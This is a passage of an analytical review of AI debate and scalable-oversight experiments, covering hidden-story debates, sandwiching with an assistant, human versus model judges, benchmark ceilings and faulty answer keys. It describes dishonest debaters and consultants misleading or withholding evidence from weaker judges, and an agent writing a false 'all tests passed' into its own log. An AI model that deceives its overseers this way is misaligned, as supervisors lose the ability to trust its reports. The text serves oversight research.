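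| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 47 questions | Quotations only | 76% | Consultancy, 54%; no help, 48% | +22; +28 |

Hiding the story pushes the accuracy of direct answers down towards 50%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Judges who had five minutes with the story had much less room, because they were already right about 81% of the time, excluding abstentions, without reading any arguments. That is close to the 84% that judges achieved in human debates over hidden stories, although the questions differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

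### How quotations reach the judge

In the system Khan and colleagues built, a debater searches the story for passages that favour its answer and puts them inside quotation tags. The program checks each quotation for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it does not, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The opponent has the same story and can quote what the first debater left out, or point out that a claim has no quotation behind it. The judge then compares the two selections.

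An exact match shows only that the words occur in the story. A character may have been lying when he said them, or the next sentence may reverse their meaning, and the judge will learn this only if the opponent brings it up. Consultancy has no opponent, and in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts in this experiment, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant who was avoiding it. The researchers point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or whether it doesn't exist.

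Debate often fails because the debater with the right answer misses the best passage. This contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts with models and 46% with people. Both research teams find this encouraging, because a more capable debater should make fewer such mistakes. But a more capable opponent should also be better at misleading the judge, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies.

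### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

Debate over a hidden story looks a lot like a search problem. The judge is missing a few sentences, whose meaning is usually plain once a debater finds them. If this is mostly what happens, high accuracy shows that two opposed debaters usually find the right sentences. It is much weaker evidence that a judge can tell a sound argument from a flawed one.

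Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge did worst with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did best by a wide margin with quotations alone, and adding arguments made it less accurate. Arguments had also failed to help the human judges in 2022 who already had quotations. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read, but 13 of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form still said they mostly relied on the quotations.

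The same team had first tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting a single model on nine of ten benchmarks, including MMLU. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On GPQA, the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on MMLU questions when GPT-4 argued both sides.

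They argue that a judge with the same information as the debaters can answer alone and ignore the debate, while a much weaker judge cannot weigh the arguments properly. Hiding the text let them use their most capable model as the judge and still make it depend on the debaters. They also recommend QuALITY because its long stories offer quotations for either side, whereas a model assigned the wrong answer to an MMLU question often concedes.

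These are sensible reasons for choosing a testbed, but they affect what the results mean. Researchers looked for a setting where debate works and found one after it had failed in others. The success on QuALITY shows that debate can help, but gives little idea of how often it would help on tasks chosen for other reasons. The failures are not strong evidence either, because they come from 2023 models that had not been trained to debate. The later nine-task comparison by Kenton and colleagues is a more systematic test.

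Some findings are also hard to explain by search alone. Judges of human consultancies saw more of the story than judges of debates but were less accurate, so the amount of text seen does not explain the debate judges' higher accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation. The judge of "The Cool War" also had to work out the order of events, which no single quotation contained.

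The 2022 results also do not isolate the effect of visible text. Michael and colleagues list other differences from their own design. The 2022 debates ended after at most one rebuttal, so writers did not have to keep defending a claim until the judge's doubts were resolved, and judges could not ask questions. Both later teams also kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which probably removed many of the interpretive questions that had caused trouble before.

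A cleaner test would give a blind judge passages selected by a neutral search tool, with no debaters. If the judge were as accurate as with debate, debate's benefit would come mainly from finding evidence. If the judge were much less accurate, the opponent would be contributing something that search does not. Neither of the hidden-story experiments included this baseline.

### A supervisor cannot read everything either

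Hiding the story is an artificial restriction, since the judge could have read it in half an hour, but people who supervise advanced AI systems may actually face a similar one. Someone responsible for a codebase of several million lines, or for an agent that has logged every step of a week of experiments, cannot read all the code or logs, however skilled they are. Somebody or something else has to choose which parts they see, and if only the system under review makes that choice, it can leave out the parts that count against it.

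Michael and colleagues argue that hiding information from the judge simulates a debate between systems that know much more than the judge, and does so better than a time limit. They add that the source material is much too large to fit into the debate, as it would be for a hard scientific question. Their judges needed to see only about 970 characters of stories that averaged 27,700. If the decisive evidence stays about as short when the material grows, a judge could settle a dispute about a codebase a thousand times longer than a story without reading more.

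This defence also answers the 2022 results. In five minutes, a judge can search much of a 5,000-word story but almost none of a million lines of code. As the material grows, a supervisor with limited time becomes more like one who can see none of it, so the later experiments may be the better model of supervision at scale. Consultancy would probably also get worse as the material grows, because a dishonest expert would have more places to hide evidence.

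The defence is right about volume, and much of the evidence in software work can be quoted. A program can match a quoted line of code or log entry to its source as exactly as a quoted sentence from a story, and it can add the file and line number. A real supervisor also has an advantage over the blind judges, because they can open the file and read the text around the quotation.

That advantage changes the baseline, though. Without debate, a code supervisor would search the repository, run the tests and read the riskiest files rather than guess between two answers. Gains of 28 or 34 points over someone with no access to the story are therefore a poor guide to what debate would add. The 2022 judges were in some ways closer to this supervisor, since they could skim the text and look up quotations in context, and the arguments did not help them.

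A verified quotation can also be weaker evidence outside fiction. Nobody in the debate can alter the story, and the story largely settles what is true in it. An agent's log, however, may contain text that the agent wrote. If the agent wrote "all tests passed" when they had not, a quotation of that false statement would still pass the check. Checking quotations therefore requires records that the agent cannot edit, such as output captured by a separate system. Khan and colleagues likewise expect useful debates to depend on trusted sources or data.

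### Evidence that nobody can quote

Even on carefully filtered questions about short stories, some right answers were hard to support with quotations. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, and in 14% of them the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Because these figures cover only the wrong verdicts, and we don't know how many such questions judges got right, we can't calculate how much more likely judges are to err on them. The figures do show that debate has trouble with evidence that can't be quoted, even on the tasks that suit it best.

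Some evidence in research and code cannot be quoted, such as the absence of something. A program may lack a check on its inputs, or a study may lack a control group, and the debater who notices has no passage to quote. Debate can partly deal with this, because if one debater claims that no check exists, the other can refute the claim by quoting the check. If the other debater quotes nothing, the judge has to treat that as proof that the check is missing, which is reasonable only if that debater has searched well. The debater with the right answer often missed the best passage in a short story, so failing to quote a check from a million lines of code would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

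Other faults are spread across many places. Two functions may each be correct alone but fail together, or a result may depend on a pattern across hundreds of experimental runs. Even if debaters quoted every part, the judge would still need to understand how the parts interact, which is the kind of reasoning the story experiments test least.

Some evidence does not exist until somebody produces it. Reading a program does not always reveal whether it will crash under heavy use, and a disputed research finding may need another experiment. Even if the judge could order such tests, the debaters would argue over which one to run and how to interpret it. Those disputes did not come up in debates about stories, where all the evidence was already in the text.

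Buhl and colleagues worry about knowledge that its owner cannot easily justify. Michael and colleagues give the examples of expert intuition, linguistic knowledge and know-how about specialised tasks, which people build up from many cases. In their study, debaters could defend an answer with a few claims and a small part of the text. A model that learned a pattern from many training examples might have no comparable passages to cite as evidence.

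A quotation helps only a judge who understands it. Khan and colleagues state that their stronger and weaker parties differed only in access to information. Their results, like those of Michael and colleagues, are evidence about closing an information gap. They don't show whether debate can close a skill gap, as when a supervisor can see the code but cannot follow it.

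## Tests of knowledge and reasoning where nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge with a skill gap may lack a fact, such as what a library function does, or may know all the relevant facts and fail to reason correctly from them. A stronger system can supply the missing fact in a sentence, and the judge then only has to decide whether to believe it. Poor reasoning is harder to fix this way, because the judge has to use the same reasoning to assess the help.

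Researchers have tested both weaknesses with exam questions, logic puzzles and scientific claims. People answered exam questions much more accurately when they could consult a model, but judges were often about as accurate after a debate as they were alone.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

In their 2022 sandwiching experiment on MMLU and five-minute QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues gave participants a 52-billion-parameter language model assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and could restart the conversation if they suspected it had said something false. The software did not give the assistant the test question, so participants had to work out what to ask.

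Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers also scored the assistant alone, both when given just the question and in a stronger set-up where it wrote 20 chains of reasoning and a scoring model picked the best.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
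| Assistant alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored higher than either people alone or the best version of the assistant alone, by about ten points or more. On the scale that Khan and colleagues later used for debate, individual participants closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rough because the expert score of 90% is the dataset creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

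The participants' notes suggest where the improvement came from. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the question as a whole, and asked separately whether each option was true or false to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. The assistant mostly filled in facts or found passages, and the people did much of the reasoning. These results are good evidence about oversight when the system knows more than its supervisor, but they don't show what happens when it reasons better.

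The assistant also made people more confident than they should have been. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions the weighted vote reached the maximum possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them, and concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

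### What the simplifications leave out

Bowman and colleagues argue that success with a fixed model is nearly as good as success with one that participants can retrain, because a team that gets reliable answers by talking to the model could later train it on those answers. That is plausible for accuracy, but training could also teach the model which false statements its users accept, which can't happen with a fixed model.

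Because the tests used stored answers instead of experts, nobody could measure how well an expert would have done using the same model. An expert reviewing a medical answer might object to a missing warning or misleading emphasis, but an answer key shows only whether the chosen letter was right.

The researchers made another compromise by revealing the correct answer after each question, so that participants could see which strategies worked. This barely affected accuracy, which rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. However, supervisors of a stronger system would have to decide for themselves when their method had become reliable, which the participants did not have to do.

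The assistant wasn't trying to deceive anyone, either. It usually accepted participants' corrections, even wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues note that debate would be a harder test, because it gives a model a reason to make the best case for a false answer.

### Debate on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran that harder test in 2024. They hid a text from the judge in three of their nine tasks: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and GPQA with the expert's explanation. Five others were closed tasks: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA and GSM8KQA. The ninth, MMMU, used college-level questions with images that the judge could also see. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

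Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. For each turn in a debate, it wrote four drafts and chose the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks, which earlier work had shown only for QuALITY. The comparison with direct answering depended on whether the judge was missing a text:

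| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself.

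Kenton and colleagues put little weight on the top and bottom rows for closed tasks. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability to close. They conclude from the other two judges that debate has a small benefit or none. That seems right, and there may be no benefit. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when four judges were tested, because a standard correction would require a value below 0.0125.

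Changing the procedure hardly helped. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and selecting the most persuasive of four drafts did not noticeably improve their accuracy over a single draft. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that a weak judge relies on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning it has just read.

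They also compared five debaters of varying strength, using chess-style ratings. All five had an advantage when arguing for the right answer. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, but on closed tasks both debater strength and judge accuracy varied less. Khan and colleagues found a much stronger improvement on QuALITY, and this kind of improvement matters most for overseeing future systems.

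### Judges who ignored the winning argument

The most informative part of the study may be Kenton and colleagues' review of 24 debates on closed tasks in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Half the debates came from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA.

In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA failures, the judge made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. In the QuALITY failures, by contrast, the honest debater often missed the best passage. A more capable debater would probably find more of those passages, but it is less clear that it could get a judge to follow a deduction.

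The TruthfulQA failures had more varied causes. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited its answer. Two came from poor debating, two from a judge who considered only part of the question, and one from a logical error. The last was impossible to settle without outside information. If ambiguity causes half of the failures even in a dataset with stored answers, it could cause more in research, where people often disagree about what a question means.

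Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic for two reasons. They only prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory concerns debaters trained on the judge's verdicts. They also suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage. Developers tune models to answer questions, and choose tuning methods partly by how well the models score on question-answering tests, so models get far more training in answering directly than in weighing two opposing cases. Training them to judge might change the result.

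Lack of practice could explain why the judge ignored correct objections, but this is still a hypothesis. Training the judge would require debates with known winners, which exist for logic puzzles but may be hard to find for research. Training the debaters could help or hurt, because it would improve the dishonest one too. The debaters here were models that developers had already tuned for honesty, which may have made the false side easier to beat.

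### When the model chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues also studied the open forms of consultancy and debate by selecting the sessions where the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's own answer was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected a few more correct answers but caught far more wrong ones. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. On closed tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either procedure, while weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

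Overall accuracy hides what matters here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84% of the time, and catches none of its mistakes. Another judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. This judge's accuracy is

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 84%

The two judges look identical on a benchmark, but if a developer used their verdicts as the reward in training, the agreeable judge would reward all of the model's mistakes and the other only half. The second judge would also withhold reward from a tenth of the correct answers, which is a real problem but probably a less dangerous one.

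This is the best evidence for debate on closed tasks, and it is easy to miss in the comparison with direct answering. It suggests that oversight experiments should report accuracy separately for cases where the stronger system is wrong, because those are the cases that matter in a safety argument.

### People and models judging the same kind of debate

The nine-task study had no human judges, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided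 that such flights were not viable.

Judges chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. The debaters relied on what they had learned in training and had no source documents that the judge lacked. The researchers told human judges not to look anything up.

The study had 507 human judges across five experiments. Its main result comes from 92 judges who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with nineteen switching from the false statement to the true one and four switching the other way. In a separate group of 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

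The starting point was low partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges held a false general belief that inclined them towards the false statement. One such belief was that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate helped these judges most, raising their scores from 20.0% to 44.4%.

The improvement is probably real, but the final accuracy is poor. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance (50%). The interval for the final difference between debate and consultancy runs from roughly −6 to +24 points. Combining verdicts seems to help. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups reached 65.3% accuracy.

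Model judges started much higher and reacted in different ways:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

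The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not statistically significant, and the rise for GPT-5.2 is barely significant. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B lost nearly 25 points and ended up scoring close to chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included most of these facts, so they had little to gain from debate. The human result seems similar to the MMLU result from 2022, since both times a better-informed system gave people information they didn't have. It also fits a condition from other recent work, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

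Prior knowledge does not explain all of the results. The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but lowered it by one or two for Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas debate had moved people with the false belief towards the truth. The instructions may partly explain this, because the model was supposed both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

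### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Results with model judges apply to people only if the models make mistakes where people do, and on this evidence a model's reaction to debate predicts a person's poorly. A researcher who used GPT-5.2 in place of human judges would have concluded that debate helps, while one who used Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that it does harm. The same doubt applies to the nine-task comparison, where the baseline was a model answering directly. People who know less than GPT-3.5 might gain more from the same debates, or follow them less well.

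In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, so their advantage over the judges was partly one of information. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

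Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from turning fewer correct judgements into wrong ones. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up right only 49.3% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about five points and not statistically significant.

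When GPT-4o judged the debates instead, it scored 69.8%, almost exactly the same as people. But when Rahman and colleagues had it judge the same claims that people had judged, its verdict matched the person's only 67.9% of the time. Comparing only the averages would therefore overstate how well it can stand in for human judges.

With two possible verdicts, the person and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If w is the share of sessions in which both are wrong, and the two accuracy figures apply to these same sessions, then

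agreement = (1 − 0.299 − 0.302 + w) + w = 0.399 + 2w

Setting this equal to 0.679 gives w = 0.14. People were wrong in 29.9% of sessions, so the model shared a little under half of their mistakes. Some of this mismatch is ordinary variation between judges, since two people would not agree on every claim either. But a debater who learned to exploit this model's errors would learn largely different tricks from those that work on people, and a researcher who corrected the model's errors could leave many human errors uncorrected.

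Rahman and colleagues tried to make the model more like their participants by giving it the participants' demographic details and beliefs. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, while its agreement with people after debate stayed about the same, at 66.1%. The researchers see this as promising for automated supervision, and it may be. But the model became a worse imitation of human judgement, because it was now eight points more accurate than the participants. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage when they gave models beliefs, so the effect seems to depend on the instructions and the subject.

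Model judges can't replace trials with people, but they are still useful for finding out cheaply which procedures deserve one, and for studying systems that will use those same models as judges. These experiments tested human judges on exam questions and factual claims, but tested debates about pure logic only with model judges. None of them measured whether a person notices a flaw in a deduction when a debater points it out, which is close to what a code reviewer has to do.

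### When models reach the ceiling

In 2022, MMLU suited sandwiching because the model's abilities fell between those of non-experts and experts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that frontier models now routinely score above 90% on it, which is a rough estimate of expert performance. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA's Diamond subset when the benchmark came out, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* records, but frontier models are now near its ceiling.

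The dataset can't show that models have overtaken the experts on Diamond. The experts' 65% is for the full set of questions. On Diamond the two expert checkers score 100% by construction, which doesn't show how other experts would do. But an expert who disagrees with the model is no longer an obvious authority, so disagreements have to be settled by the answer key, which can't provide an explanation or change in response to an objection.

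The gap between model and judge has also narrowed for model judges and widened for human ones. A recent, inexpensive model may already know most of the answers, so debate can do little to improve its verdicts. A small enough model has plenty of room to improve, but Gemma 7B and Gemma 3 4B both did worse with debate than alone. Researchers would need judges between these extremes, and that range shifts with every generation of models. When GPQA was released, GPT-4 scored barely higher than the 34% achieved by human non-experts. That gap is now very large, so GPQA may be a better test of oversight by human judges than it was then.

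A model that scores near the maximum on a test makes few mistakes for a judge to catch. Researchers can still assign a debater the wrong answer, but assigned wrong answers are not a good substitute for real mistakes. In the nine-task study, judges were worse at spotting wrong answers that the consultant had chosen itself than those the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues think this is because models make mistakes on the harder questions.

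If a model gets 95% of the 198 Diamond questions right, it makes about ten real mistakes. If judges catch five of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Adding more judges would narrow the uncertainty about how well judges do on those ten questions, but would hardly narrow it for mistakes in general.

### Faulty answer keys and memorised questions

Some of those ten mistakes may come from errors in the answer key. As models improve, faulty keys account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded answers on six physics benchmarks, and 63% of the apparent errors audited were traced to faults in the benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar though smaller effect in questions with images. Twelve models all failed the same 695 of 23,250 questions, and 27.8% of those were defective.

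GPQA Diamond is cleaner than most datasets but not perfect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 questions where stronger models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. This pattern could mean that the key is wrong, but a well-designed trap would also produce it, and non-specialists can't tell the difference. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes hand checks of three suspect Diamond questions. One had independent evidence that its key was wrong, one was ambiguous, and one repeated a wrong option. The paper also warns against treating agreement between models as proof of a bad key, since models can share a gap in knowledge.

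How much this matters depends on where the bad keys fall. If a fraction η of the keys on two-option questions are wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy

(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)

and a true gain from a₁ to a₂ will appear as

(1 − 2η)(a₂ − a₁)

An earlier survey cited in *MMGist* found that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten major datasets. At that rate, a gain of 5.6 points would be measured as about 5.2, a difference that hardly matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons between models remain valid despite label errors because every model answers the same questions. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, dropping 140 flagged questions changed the average gap between two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

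Debate may be an exception, because errors in the answer key can affect it differently from another procedure tested on the same questions. When the key marks the correct answer as wrong, the debater assigned that answer is defending the truth. If debate works, it will move the judge towards that answer, and the experiment will count this as a failure. If four questions in a hundred had this problem, a procedure that moved the judge from the key's answer to the correct one on all four would lose four percentage points of measured accuracy.

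Gains are small when accuracy is already near the ceiling. GPT-5.2's gain was a net change of 11 verdicts out of 198. The 198 verdicts came from about 100 statement pairs, each shown in two orders, so the whole gain could come from six pairs. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources, but no experts in those fields verified the pairs. A few ambiguous pairs could therefore produce the gain or conceal a larger one.

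A judge can also answer correctly without knowing the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags 49% of MMLU questions because a model picked the right option from the choices alone. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, but others probably come from clues in the wording. Such clues raise the judge's accuracy before the debate starts, as does contamination, which means that the model saw the test questions during training. Both therefore make debate appear to help less.

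Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the disappointing result on closed tasks, because the judges were well short of perfect and there must have been many answers they had not memorised. It may still have made direct answering look stronger than it would on new work. Contamination also helps the stronger system, since a debater that remembers the answer will seem better informed than it would be about an unsettled research question. Bowman and colleagues raised a broader version of this worry in 2022, noting that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so training had partly prepared their assistant for the test. They expect oversight to matter most on tasks less like anything in a model's training.

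## From two fixed options to answers the model writes itself

Most debate experiments so far have given the judge two answers, one right and one wrong. A developer who asks a model for a program or a research plan gets one piece of work and has to decide whether it is any good. Judging a single piece of work is harder, even if the subject, the judge and the length of the work stay the same.

### What a second option tells the judge

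A question with two fixed options gives the judge four kinds of help that have nothing to do with the subject:

- Exactly one option is right. A judge who can refute one answer can accept the other without understanding why it is right.
- The wrong answer is on view. The judge can look for the points where the two answers differ and ignore everything else.
- Errors occur at a known rate. Half of the answers are wrong, so the judge knows how suspicious to be.
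- Right and wrong cover every case. No answer is mostly right, or right on one reading of the question.

The judge of the question on "The Cool War" could accept answer A after rejecting B's account. Someone reviewing a program can't decide by elimination in this way, because nobody supplies a correct version for comparison, and failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Rephrasing the task as a two-option question restores some of this help. For example, "Does this program meet its specification?" has one right answer, as long as the specification is clear. But the judge still can't learn from the question what a correct program would look like or how often the model makes mistakes.

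### What the comparison is worth

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose we can write a judge's impression of how suspicious a piece of work looks as a number. Sound work sometimes looks more suspicious than flawed work. In the simplest version of the theory, the numbers for each kind of work follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for flawed work is higher by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"). A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two apart.

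A judge who sees one sound answer and one flawed answer should reject the more suspicious one. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

accuracy in choosing between two answers = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A judge who sees only one answer needs a cut-off, and rejects anything that looks more suspicious than that. An unbiased judge puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, which makes both kinds of error equally likely:

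accuracy on one answer judged alone = Φ(d′/2)

A judge who scores 85% on two-option questions, about the level people reached in debates over hidden stories, has a d′ of about 1.47. With the same knowledge, that judge would score about 77% on single answers. A judge who scores 99% on two-option questions would score 95% on single answers, making five times as many errors.

Psychologists call these two situations forced-choice and yes-no tasks. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) designed tests for both tasks that estimate people's sensitivity separately from their decision habits. Oversight experiments rarely separate sensitivity from these habits.

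The model is idealised, and 77% is an illustration rather than a prediction. Impressions of flawed work probably vary more than impressions of sound work, because some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible, but the formulas assume equal variation. For this reason, *Visual processing* uses a measure of sensitivity from vision research that does not make this assumption. The formulas also assume that the judge forms the two impressions independently, which is doubtful in a debate where each side attacks the other.

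The loss could well be larger than the formulas suggest. A hard question may make both answers look suspicious, and a judge who compares them can ignore the doubt they share. If the judge's impressions of the two answers had a correlation of 0.5, 85% accuracy on pairs would correspond to only 70% on single answers. The loss could also be smaller, since test writers choose wrong options that will tempt the reader, and a model's own mistakes could be easier to spot. In the nine-task study, however, judges found the consultant's own mistakes harder to catch than assigned ones.

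### When flaws are rare

A capable model may produce flawed work much less than half the time. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the judge is right 77% of the time on both flawed and sound outputs. The judge catches about 15 of the flawed outputs and misses about 5, but it also flags about 225 of the 980 sound ones. Somebody then has to recheck about 240 outputs, nearly a quarter of the total, and only about 6% of them are actually flawed.

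The judge can move the cut-off, but each choice has a cost:

| Judge's policy | Flawed outputs caught, of 20 | Sound outputs flagged, of 980 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off halfway between the averages | 15 | 227 | 77% |
| Catch 19 of the 20 flaws | 19 | 560 | 44% |
| Make overall accuracy as high as possible | About 0.5 | About 0.3 | 98% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |

When flaws are this rare, even a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be sound than flawed. A judge therefore gets the highest accuracy by approving almost everything.

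Lie-detection researchers have the same problem. *Deceptively simple* explains that when a test contains more true messages than lies, people who tend to believe what they hear will score well even if they can't detect lies. This is another reason to report a judge's accuracy on flawed and sound work separately.

When flaws are rare, the judge also has to be much better than the benchmark score suggests. To catch 15 of the 20 flaws and have half of its flags be correct, it would need a d′ of about 2.9, which corresponds to about 98% accuracy on two-option questions.

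### When neither answer is right

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published experiments that dropped the guarantee of one right answer. In one format, two copies of a model each wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker judge could accept both, one or neither. The tasks were grid puzzles and Python problems, and the Python problems came from a partly repaired version of the BigCodeBench dataset.

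Debate did worse than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. The largest difference came from Python problems where both programs failed the dataset's tests. When GPT-5-mini wrote the programs and GPT-5-nano judged them, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time when the two programmers defended their work without answering each other.

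Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one must be right. That inference is correct on a two-option test but wrong here. But a judge who reasoned this way would accept one program and reject the other, and so approve about half of the wrong programs. The judge approved 90% of them across all the debates in this format. General credulity seems a better explanation, and Elasky and Nakasako also report early signs that their judges favour "both correct".

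A follow-up paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), attributes the fault to the dataset instead. In one BigCodeBench problem, the program must return a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten values, which both debaters' programs returned. The judge accepted both programs, but they failed the dataset's test, which required nine values. A review of all 1,140 problems, done mostly by language models, found at least one fault in 57% of them, most often a specification with more than one reasonable reading.

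If many of the "wrong" programs were fine, the judge was right to accept them and the score of 11% is misleading. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a rerun on the repaired problems. Either way, some programs were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. These specifications come from a widely used benchmark, and an ordinary request to a coding agent is likely to be vaguer.

### A critic who may agree

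For their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A solution counts only if every cell is right.

In this procedure, the same model plays both a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic examines it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. The two then speak for two rounds, without seeing what the other writes in that round, and neither can change sides. A weaker judge sees the whole problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

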